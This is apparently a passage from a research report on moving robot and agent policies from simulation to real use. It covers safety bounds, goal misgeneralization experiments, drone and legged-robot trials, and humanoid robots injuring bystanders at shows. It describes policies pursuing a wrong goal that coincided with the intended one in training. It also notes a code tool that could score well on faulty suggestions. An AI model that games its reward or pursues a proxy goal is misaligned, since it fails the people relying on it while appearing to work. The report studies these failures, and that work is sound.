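The first term, d, applies only if the policy meets the limit whenever it has the correct z, including the z of the real environment. Han and Feng therefore assume that the real environment lies within the range of simulated ones. A corridor with unusual friction can satisfy this assumption, but a corridor with a person in it cannot if every simulated corridor was empty, because no setting of mass or friction describes a person.

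The quantity ε(N_real) is the expected distance between the estimated z and the correct one. The proof requires it to shrink towards zero as real data accumulate, which is reasonable if the environment stays the same. But a cart that has spent ten minutes estimating the friction of a dry floor will have the wrong estimate when it reaches a wet one. Han and Feng leave changing environments to future work. The error is largest when the robot first moves, because it has no real data yet.

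L_c is the most the expected cost can change per unit of error in z. It is finite only if the cost changes gradually with z. If a cart can stop in time at one friction value but not at a slightly lower one, L_c may be very large.

Nobody can observe the correct z, so Han and Feng calibrate both L_c and ε in simulation. They use an estimate from a very large sample in place of the correct z, then measure how far estimates from smaller samples differ from it and how much the cost changes. Their bound on the harm from an inaccurate simulator therefore depends on numbers from that simulator. They state this as an assumption and recommend high percentiles to be cautious, but they used the median, so about half of the simulated environments have higher values.

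To cancel the extra term, the method makes the policy more cautious until its expected cost has fallen by at least L_c × ε(N_real), then relaxes this caution as data accumulate. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, a policy trained under a single set of conditions had an average cost of 29.6 in new environments. Estimating z reduced the cost to 10.1, slightly over the limit, and the added caution reduced it to 8.9. Some of the new environments were outside the training range, such as a robot with twice its normal mass when training had stopped at one and a half times, so the method worked somewhat beyond its own assumptions. But all of these environments were simulated, so the result does not test whether calibration in simulation carries over to a real machine.

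### Average cost and the worst event

Both bounds limit the expected cost, but the actual cost can vary widely between runs. For the robot that falls and cannot get up, the average is 9.0, but about 63% of runs have a cost below 1 because the robot stays upright so long that discounting removes most of the later cost. In nearly 10% of runs, it falls within the first hundred steps, and the cost exceeds 36.

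A limit on the average still restricts how common bad runs can be. If the expected cost is at most 5, no more than one run in ten can cost 50 or more, because those runs alone would otherwise push the average above 5. Lobel and Parr's proof also implies that if the total variation distance is at most ε in every state, the real and simulated chances of having fallen by step t differ by at most 1 − (1−ε)^t. For ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this limit is 63%, which is exactly the chance that the robot has fallen.

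Neither calculation limits how bad a single event can be. In the simulation lemma, severity affects the bound only through c_max, which the designers choose. If they give a scuffed wall a cost of 1 and a serious injury a cost of 1,000, c_max becomes 1,000 and the bound for a 0.1% mismatch rises from 9.9 to 9,900. Giving the injury a lower cost would shrink the bound without making the injury less severe.

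Han and Feng's cautious policy evaluates an action by its worst outcomes, for example by averaging the worst tenth. This gives severe outcomes more weight, but the measure is still an average, and their guarantee still applies to expected cost.

Any total variation distance above zero leaves room for a catastrophe, provided that the catastrophe is rare enough. Ruling one out requires an assumption about which conditions can occur at all. For example, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second that starts to brake 0.8 metres before a stationary obstacle will stop in time on any floor with a friction coefficient of at least 0.2, even after a delay of a tenth of a second. This guarantee holds however often the floor is wet, but not if spilled oil lowers the friction below 0.2 or a patient steps out half a metre in front of the cart.

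## Can a policy work well in the new setting and still pursue the wrong goal?

A policy can work well in the new setting and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the makers of the delivery cart correctly reward it for bringing medicines to the nurses' station, but on every training floor the station is at the far end of the corridor. A policy that goes to the end of the corridor then earns the same reward as one that goes to the nurses' station. On a ward where the station is halfway along, the cart may avoid beds and people but drive past the station and park at the end wall without delivering the medicines.

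A policy can keep its skill in a new setting but pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. ("Pursue" describes how the policy behaves and does not imply that it wants anything.) Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguish it from two other failures. One is a loss of skill, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible, like a cart that jams itself against a bed. The other is a badly written reward, under which a policy scores well while doing something its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, and the policy scores badly by it in the new setting.

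The same team devised a calculation to distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill. It compares how likely the observed path would be if the policy were heading for some goal with how likely it would be if the policy were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so most studies just watch where the policy goes.

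Langosco and colleagues consider a policy that pursues the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than one that loses its skill, because lost skill can cause only accidents. Accidents are still serious when a heavy robot cart moves among patients. But staff soon notice a cart that jams or wobbles, whereas one that drives smoothly to the wrong place looks as if it works.

### The coin at the end of the level

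The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one route. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers moved it to random reachable places but kept the game's physics and reward the same. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

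An agent that pursues the wrong goal can still pick up many coins because they lie in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That score might pass for a mediocre success without the baseline agent, which was included to measure how often an agent gets the coin in passing and got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

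The original training levels varied a great deal in layout, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

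### Why good training scores cannot reveal the error

If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, those rewards cannot show which goal the policy has learned. Longer training does not help, and the usual test on new levels does not help either if the coin is at the end of those too.

Including a few exceptions in training may also not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can still produce a policy with the wrong goal, though not that it will, when it stops slightly short of the best possible score, as real training does. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the coincidence breaks in 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it fails every one of those levels, so training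 that accepts anything within 0.01 of the best score can accept it. In a target task where the coincidence nearly always breaks, the same policy would nearly always fail.

The team then tested how many exceptions training needs, using three simulated mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With ordinary domain randomization, the wrong goal persisted in two of the mazes until about 10% of levels were exceptions. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

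One alternative to domain randomization concentrates training on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the policy's own score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training returns to those levels often. When the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of the maze levels, every regret-based version learned the right goal, while domain randomization did not.

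The method depends on estimating the best possible score, and in the keys-and-chests maze one version did worse than domain randomization because its estimates were so poor. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way of producing them. If the cheese is always in the corner and the program can't move it, there are no unusual levels to select.

### What settles the choice between two goals

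When a reward is consistent with more than one goal, which goal the policy learns depends on details of the network and its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result, then found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Two robots trained on the same data with the same reward might therefore learn different goals.

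Agents can still choose consistently between objects in a new setting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach a coloured shape, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were absent from its training. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to calculate a single score for every object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in training had required this consistency. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did.

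An agent retrained on a new target also still favoured features of the old one. If the two targets shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. A robot trained in simulation and retrained on site could likewise keep part of its old goal, but these experiments used coloured shapes in a maze, so we can't use their percentages to estimate the risk for robots.

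### Robots that do the wrong task well

The robots in the next experiments learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. Researchers usually call the robots' error *shortcut learning*, but it arises from the same kind of coincidence.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave the instruction for one task but used the other task's camera position, the arm tended to do the task that matched the camera position. Its success rate on the requested task was 0.2, and its "shortcut degree", a human rating of how far it did the wrong task, was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is best. After the team added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the success rate rose to 0.75 and the shortcut degree fell to 0.

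More variety can also make things worse. In a simulated version, the team increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but used each position for only one task. One policy's success rate in new combinations of position and task fell to zero, because every added position was another reliable clue to the task.

Newer robot policies still have this problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated arm on one group of tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right, then tested them with the views swapped. An ordinary policy never completed the requested task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. A policy trained to separate the task from its appearance succeeded 58% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.05.

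A policy that pursues the wrong goal may still have the skill to pursue the right one. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, tested this on a real robot arm that often took the nearest object instead of the one it was told to take. They left the policy's network unchanged and nudged the arm's movements towards a target position, which came from a person's click, direction keys or a separate vision model. The arm's score rose from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counted as half. The nudges can only make existing motions more likely, so most of the missing performance came from choosing the wrong object. However, the method depends on a correct target, since a wrong one sends the arm to the wrong place.

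### Safety rules learned from the wrong cue

A policy can also learn the wrong rule about what to avoid. Suppose the delivery cart has a camera and every foam block on the test floor is orange. A cart that avoids solid objects and a cart that avoids orange objects would then have the same collisions and receive the same cost signal. In the hospital, the cart that learned to avoid orange objects would swerve around an orange poster and drive into a grey bed frame.

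The cost limit offers little protection. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per run, the cart averages 0.03 among orange blocks, and 1% of training runs put a grey block in its path. If the cart hits every grey block, its average rises only to about 0.04, so it still meets the limit. On a ward where four runs in five have something grey in the way, the cart would average at least 0.8 collisions per run.

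In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot arm made this type of error when pulling books from a shelf. It had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but the horizontal pull usually appeared with a white background. When tested against a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers traced the failures to specific demonstrations and rebalanced the data, which raised the success rate to 84%.

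Systems that learn to judge danger from images face the same difficulty, because images also contain details unrelated to the danger. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to rate each camera image on named criteria, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room left to manoeuvre. Naming the criteria makes the labels less likely to depend on a coincidence such as colour, although the network trained on those labels still receives the whole image. The method also looks for pairs of images that the criteria ranked in the wrong order, and uses a larger model to propose a criterion that would have distinguished them.

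Telling a robot the rule in words does not reliably fix the problem either. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that a written safety instruction can have little effect on the actions of a general-purpose robot policy. They trained a separate safety mechanism to follow such instructions, but it generalized only partly to constraints it was not trained on.

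A learned safety rule can still work when colours change. The safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) still stepped in correctly when the blocks in front of the robot had different colours from those in training. Engineers have to find out case by case whether a rule depends on colour.

### Breaking the coincidence on purpose

To reveal a wrong goal, a test must create situations in which the two candidate goals lead to different behaviour. For the cart, engineers can move the nurses' station, paint some blocks grey and hang something orange on the wall. They should report collisions separately for each colour, because an overall average could hide the difference. Once they know what to vary, they need few trials. If the cart hit at least half of the grey blocks in its path, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance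 of avoiding ten in a row.

What the policy does when it fails also matters. With the camera position swapped, the arm's success rate was zero, and the shortcut degree showed that it was often doing the other task. The success rate alone can't distinguish this from confusion about the view, and the two failures call for different training data.

A single test may not separate all the goals that coincided in training. After moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues knew that their agent was not pursuing the coin, but its goal could have been either to move right or to reach the wall. They then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued straight through. However, the network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the policy and this network had learned different wrong goals from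 the same training.

Engineers can test a policy in some altered scenes without a robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used an AI video model to predict how Google's robot policies would behave in such scenes. The model predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than new backgrounds or added clutter, and trials on real robots confirmed this. The videos also showed a policy that was told to put a pink brush in a bowl reaching instead for a banana, a more familiar object.

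All these tests require somebody to suspect the coincidence that the policy relies on. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on very large robot datasets use shortcuts, but could not say which coincidences those policies relied on. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may not help, because a coin and a wall are both familiar and only their arrangement is new.

### Software agents built on language models

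Agents without bodies can make the same mistake. Developers turn a language model, which generates text, into an agent by letting it call *tools*, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. They often train such agents by reinforcement learning in test environments with simulated tools. For example, an agent might be rewarded for booking the cheapest flight in a test environment that always lists that flight first. It could learn to book the first flight on the list instead. On a live site that sorts by departure time, it would still complete the booking, but for the wrong flight.

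Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that the difference between such test environments and real use is the sim-to-real gap that roboticists already know. They classify it by the parts of a Markov decision process, and use "transitions" for what this report calls dynamics.

| Part of the task | In a robot | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
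| Observations | Noisy, delayed or blocked sensor readings | Typing errors, rephrased requests, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
| Actions | Motors that respond late or inexactly | Several similar tools, or tools with misleading names |
| Transitions | Physics that differs from the simulator's | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Rewards | A training reward that omits part of the real aim | Delays and fees that the training reward ignored |

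The scheme covers less than the five kinds of mismatch that apply to robots. It has no separate safety cost, and the only costs it mentions are time and money. If an agent deleted a customer's records, the harm would have to be counted under rewards.

Liu and colleagues tested how a change in observations affects agents by giving them the same kinds of request in several languages. With OpenAI's GPT-5, errors in tool calls rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. With Qwen3-Next-80B, they rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Both models date from 2025 and have been overtaken by newer ones. Qwen3-Next-80B made fewer errors than GPT-5 in English but far more in Chinese, so an English-only test would have picked the wrong model for Chinese users. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English, so these errors were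 not cases of pursuing the wrong goal.

Some of the proposed tests would expose an agent that pursues the wrong goal, or at least relies on the wrong cue. One adds a decoy tool with the same name as the correct tool but an empty or incorrect description, to check whether the agent chooses by name alone. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a similar test. Another proposed test adds a hidden usage fee to an attractive tool.

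Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist may also apply to language models, because developers train them in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. But Brown and Young tested only maze agents, so this is conjecture.

Developers can also narrow the gap by training on real use. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers retrain it on users' responses in cycles of one and a half to two hours. According to Behdin and colleagues, it came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Training this way removes the separate test environment, but the reward can still be flawed. If the tool is rewarded when programmers accept its suggestions, it can score well on faulty code, because programmers sometimes accept code without noticing a fault.

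## What has happened when trained robots left simulation and the laboratory?

There is far less real-world evidence about robots than about software such as Cursor Tab, whose makers can learn from hundreds of millions of real requests a day. Most of the robot tests described below had between ten and five hundred real trials, usually in places closed to the public. Within those limits, policies trained in simulation have worked well on many kinds of machine. The recent injuries to bystanders happened instead at public shows by humanoid robots, and nobody has published how the makers trained or programmed those robots.

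### Hands, legs and racing drones

OpenAI's robot hand was an early success for domain randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the company used reinforcement learning in varied simulations to train a human-sized hand to turn a block to requested positions. Over ten real trials, the hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, while a policy trained without the variation typically managed none. A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI trained the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube by carrying out moves that a conventional algorithm chose. The hand did better with a cube that had built-in sensors than when it relied on cameras alone.

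Experiments with ANYmal, a four-legged robot developed in Zurich, show how much a policy's success outside simulation can depend on one part of the simulator. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured the robot's real motors, trained a neural network to imitate them and put that network into the simulator. The policy trained there worked well on the real robot. When they trained a policy with a hand-built motor model, the real robot's legs shook violently and it could not take a step without falling. Early policies for rough ground had no cameras, so ANYmal could detect a step only by touching it. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added sensors that measure the terrain ahead and tested the robot on a mountain path.

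*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between Swift, an autonomous drone, and three human champions. The researchers trained Swift in a simulator they had corrected with data from real flights. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the other drone. The policy received Swift's position and speed and the location of the next gate, but no information about the opponent. Swift also could not keep racing after a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do, and a change in lighting could disrupt the vision system that located the gates.

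The table lists these results alongside two from 2026: the multi-fingered hand that Yu and colleagues trained with SCORE, and the wheeled robot trained to limit the penalty in its worst runs.

| Robot and task | Training | Real trials | Result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, Rubik's Cube (2019) | Reinforcement learning with domain randomization | 10 | 60% on easier scrambles, 20% on the hardest | Dropped or stuck cubes |
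| ANYmal, mountain path (2022) | Reinforcement learning on varied simulated terrain | One hike of 2.2 km | Finished in 78 minutes | No falls |
| Swift, drone races (2023) | Reinforcement learning in a corrected simulator | 25 races | 15 wins | 8 collisions, 2 slower flights |
| Multi-fingered hand, eight tasks (2026) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning in simulation | 8 to 24 per task | 89.9% success | Accidents not counted separately |
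| Wheeled robot, navigation (2026) | Reinforcement learning that weights the worst runs | 500 | 90.0% success | 0.8% of runs unsafe |

The acceptable failure rate for a robot depends on how much harm a failure does. A dropped cube does no harm, so OpenAI could call its hand a success even though it failed four times in five on the hardest scrambles. The same rate would be intolerable in a robot that lifts patients. Only the wheeled robot's researchers ran enough trials to estimate how often an uncommon failure happens, and they did so only in a familiar layout.

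Several results from 2025 come from sports. In *HITTER* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid to play table tennis, using cameras around the room to track the ball and the robot. Its longest rally with a person lasted 106 shots. An ANYmal with an arm and a racket sustained badminton rallies of up to ten shots using its own cameras. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout racing tournament in Abu Dhabi, although it had only one camera to see the course. These feats are impressive, but they are best results and don't show how often the same policies fail.

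Aljalbout and colleagues link much of the progress in walking, flight and manipulation to simulators that run thousands of robots at once. Real trials are no faster than before, and someone has to reset the robot after each one. This helps explain why a policy can make millions of attempts in simulation but only a few dozen on a real robot.

### The October 2026 quadrotor study

Few studies measure how safety changes at each stage between the training simulator and the real machine. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a drone with four rotors. The drone had to fly to a target at up to 1 metre per second while avoiding upright cylinders. The team trained it in a *differentiable simulator*, whose equations let a computer calculate directly how a small change to the policy would alter a flight. The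 paper contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which estimates the same effect from many trial runs. The policy still had to meet a cost limit.

The cost at each step, c_t, rises as the drone approaches a cylinder and goes on rising, up to a ceiling of 2, if the drone enters it. A limit on the sum of these costs would work badly, because a flight that passes many cylinders at a moderate distance can have the same total as one that hits something. The team therefore combined the steps in a way that gives most weight to the worst ones:

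$$C=\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\kappa c_t}\right)$$

T is the number of steps (300 in training), and κ, set to 20, controls how strongly the worst steps dominate C. If one step has a cost of 1 and the other 299 have a cost of 0, C is about 0.71, while the plain average is 0.003. When the team paired flights that hit a cylinder with flights that did not, the flight with the collision had the higher C in 99.8% of pairs, but the higher total cost in only 69.7%.

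In the training simulator, the policy reached its target in all 10,240 test flights but entered a cylinder in about 45 of them (0.44%). In one flight in twenty, the smallest gap between the drone and a cylinder was less than 2 centimetres. C averaged 0.57, above the training limit of 0.35, even though the simulator's physics had not changed. The test used only routes with a cylinder in the way, which were presumably harder on average than the training routes.

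The team compared the new policy with two others. One, trained with a fixed penalty for coming close, hit nothing and, in 95% of flights, stayed at least 66 centimetres clear of the cylinders, but it followed its intended speed and direction less well than the new policy. When the team doubled the number of cylinders to eight and placed them closer together, this policy reached the target in only 58.3% of flights, compared with 99.0% for the new policy. The new policy was no longer safe in this setting, though. It went at least 19 centimetres into a cylinder in one flight in twenty. The other comparison policy, trained with a weak penalty, reached the target every time but flew through a cylinder in 99% of flights, which was possible because the simulated cylinders were not solid.

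Without further training, the team then moved the new policy to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and connected it to PX4, the flight-control software that the real drone also used. Over 100 flights, the error in following the intended velocity was only 13% higher than in the training simulator. Safety worsened much more. The mean *deepest incursion*, the furthest the drone's centre went into a cylinder on each flight, rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst case was 97.1 millimetres. Tan and colleagues think the likely causes were noise that the first simulator left out and differences in how the low-level controller responded.

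Incursions must have been common, even though the mean was only 18.8 millimetres. With a standard deviation of 21.7 millimetres, at least 43 of the 100 flights must have entered a cylinder, because fewer, deeper incursions with the same mean would have produced a larger spread. The figures from the training simulator, by contrast, fit a single flight that went in by about 12 millimetres. A developer who checked only how well the drone followed its commands would have seen almost none of this.

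Finally, the team flew a real quadrotor on ten of the same 100 test cases, and it had no incursions. However, C averaged 0.836 on those flights, close to Gazebo's 0.863 and well above the 0.669 from the training simulator. If the ten cases were typical, the real drone also flew closer to its obstacles than it had in the training simulator, but stayed just outside them. In a separate test, it flew a continuous circuit of twelve legs around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 metres. It reached all twelve targets, but on one leg it went 8 centimetres into a cylinder.

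### What so few flights can show

A drone that entered a cylinder on one flight in four, on average, would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten clean flights, so ten clean flights don't rule out an unacceptably high rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would have needed about 300 flights without an incursion. If the legs are treated as independent, one incursion in twelve legs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 40%.

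The ten clean flights suggest that the drone entered cylinders less often in reality than in Gazebo. If the real drone had entered them in 43% of flights, the chance of ten clean flights in a row would have been less than one in 200. This assumes that the ten cases were a fair sample of the hundred.

The setting also removed several sources of failure that a drone could face elsewhere. Motion-capture cameras around the room helped track the drone's position, and the policy received the exact position and radius of every cylinder. The cylinders were virtual, with physical objects standing in for them. The flights therefore did not test whether a drone can find a real obstacle with its own sensors, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

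They also measured every distance from the drone's centre of mass. If the rotors extend 15 centimetres from the centre, they would hit a real cylinder while the recorded clearance was still 15 centimetres, so a flight recorded as having no incursion could have ended in a crash.

Tan and colleagues propose training with enlarged obstacles to allow for the difference between simulators. Adding 10 centimetres would have been enough for the worst of these hundred flights, but other flights might need more. The margin must also allow for the drone's size. In the narrowest gap of the circuit, a margin on each side of 10 centimetres for the mismatch and 15 for the rotors would leave a strip 51 centimetres wide for the centre of the drone.

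### Humanoids that hurt bystanders

In June 2026 a humanoid robot spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, identifies the robot as a G1, which weighs about 32 kilograms and is made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reports that the boy was not seriously injured. China News Weekly, in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reports that there was no solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by.

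According to a subheading in Prada's article, engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The article names no engineer and gives no source for the phrase, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. If both statements are true, the robot probably performed the kick on command. Neither statement shows how its makers produced the kick or whether the operator saw the boy.

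In an earlier and more serious case, which the press documented in greater detail, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, on 12 November 2025. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. Her mother described the museum's camera footage to the news service Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). She said the robot approached the children under staff control, took two steps forward, then raised a leg and spun, while her daughter stood still. A museum manager said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and "misoperated" the robot, which was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show. The mother objected that there had been no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children.

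The company that ran the exhibit told reporters that the robot was a Unitree, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (羊城晚报, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). When a reporter asked whether anyone had developed its software further, the company replied only that it provided operating services. According to 中国新闻周刊, science museums often buy Unitree robots and adapt them for their own shows. The software controlling the robot that morning may therefore not have been the manufacturer's.

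Two other cases happened in shopping centres. In Chengdu, in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly person, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. In Linyi, in March, four humanoids were performing martial arts on a stage behind a warning line. Staff had repeatedly told people to keep back, but some children climbed over the line to touch the robots, and a robot's leg struck and injured one boy. The rental firm said that once the robot had received the command, it could not break off its routine in time. *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (胡, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai on who is responsible for such injuries, reports the Linyi case and includes interviews with people in the industry.

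None of these reports establishes that reinforcement learning produced the motion, or that the robot behaved differently in public than in training. The only explanation on record for Xiangyang is human error. Only the description of Chengdu suggests that a robot departed from its routine, but an operator's mistaken command, a lost radio signal, a slipping foot or a faulty position estimate could each have sent it towards the crowd.

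### How a correct routine can injure someone

A common way to train a humanoid to kick is to record a person kicking, then reward the policy for matching the recorded movement without falling over. The policy needs to know the robot's joint angles, its tilt and its place in the routine, but not the positions of people nearby. No report establishes that the Urumqi robot worked this way. If it did, a spin kick would earn the same reward whether or not a boy was in front of the robot, at least until the foot made contact.

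Such a policy would have made no error by the standard of its task. Its training might have set limits on falls and motor heat, and the robot could have been within both at the moment of the kick. The bystander, like the people missing from the delivery cart's test floor, was never part of the task, so neither more practice nor better simulated physics would teach the policy to withhold the kick. The same reasoning applies to a routine that engineers programmed by hand.

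Swift collided with its opponents for a similar reason, since its policy flew the course as if it were alone. The races took place away from the public, so only drones were at risk. At a show, the safety of the routine depends almost entirely on the operator, the organiser and the barrier keeping people out of reach.

An operator has little time to correct a mistake. If the robot's foot takes 0.4 seconds to travel from the floor to its target, and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice the danger and press a stop button, the operator will press it 0.3 seconds after the blow. The operator would have to foresee the danger before starting the kick, when the child may still be standing somewhere else. Stopping a robot that is balanced on one leg can also make it fall.

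Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, warned against relying on a robot to recognise danger in a crowd, because children run suddenly, people block its sensors, and obstacle avoidance may be unreliable while the robot is moving. He also said many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement, because the show would look less impressive, and that operators may be unfamiliar with the emergency stop or have it out of reach. He recommended solid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, a mandatory limit on joint force, and an emergency stop within reach.

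Robot makers can also include people in the task. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Dropping to its knees could be a problem in some places, but it requires the robot to detect people, and the show routine in the example above never does this.

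### Crashes in Beijing and Hangzhou

In August 2026, a humanoid robot crashed during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Video shows it sprinting past the finish line without slowing down, hitting a padded wall, staggering backwards and falling before sparks burst from its hip. Landymore (2026) writes in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that footage from several angles makes the crash look real, though his outlet could not independently confirm it. In another practice run, a new Unitree model also failed to stop in time and hit an electrical box against the wall.

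The rules of the 2026 games required robots to run without human control, but that does not establish who or what controlled either robot in practice. Training could have caused the crash if the makers had rewarded the robot for running fast to the finish line and for nothing after it, because the policy would not have been taught to brake. A late command from an operator, motors too weak to slow the robot, or a run-off area that was too short would have looked much the same on video. A robot running at 10 metres per second needs at least 8.5 metres to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and more if it has to take several steps to avoid toppling. No published investigation has established which of these explanations is correct.

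On 22 October 2026, Unitree's H2-X, a humanoid robot unveiled the day before, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that a company video had shown the same model kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and flipping off a platform about 4 metres high. Unitree intends the H2-X for security and rescue work. Three days after the accident, the company had not commented on it. A policy error, a weak part or damage from an earlier landing could have caused it.

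The video and the accident show that companies choose what to publish. A recorded flip may be the first attempt or the fiftieth. Robots of this kind can clearly do things they couldn't do a few years ago, but a stunt video without a count of attempts can't be compared with the wheeled robot's 500 trials.

### What the missing investigations prevent anyone from concluding

Nobody can calculate an accident rate for robot shows without knowing how many there have been. The four injuries above would be a rate of one in 2,500 if there had been 10,000 shows, and one in 250,000 if there had been a million. 胡 cites estimates that robot rental in China was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026, with 153,000 companies in related businesses by April. More accidents could therefore mean that robots have become more dangerous, or only that there are more of them.

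The count of injuries is also incomplete. The Xiangyang accident drew wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after it happened, while the family was disputing compensation. A former rental operator told 胡 that he had heard of colleagues whose robots knocked into children during shows. Minor injuries that are settled with an apology or a small payment may never be reported in the press.

The evidence missing from individual cases is mostly technical. An investigator would want the operator's commands with their exact times, the robot's record of its joint positions, and the software version. If the operator sent the command to kick and the joints followed the programmed movement, the cause would lie in the routine, the operator or the layout of the site. If the joints departed from the programmed movement, the controller or the hardware would be the more likely cause. To blame a mismatch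 between training and reality, the investigator would also need to know how the makers trained the policy and how it behaved in the source task.

According to 紫牛新闻, the girl's family in Xiangyang repeatedly requested the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's running logs and an investigation report, and had received none of them. The family reached a settlement, and the company kept the terms private. The local authorities said that the parents were satisfied, and the museum continued its robot shows. Even when a settlement is good for the family, it can leave other operators with nothing to learn from.

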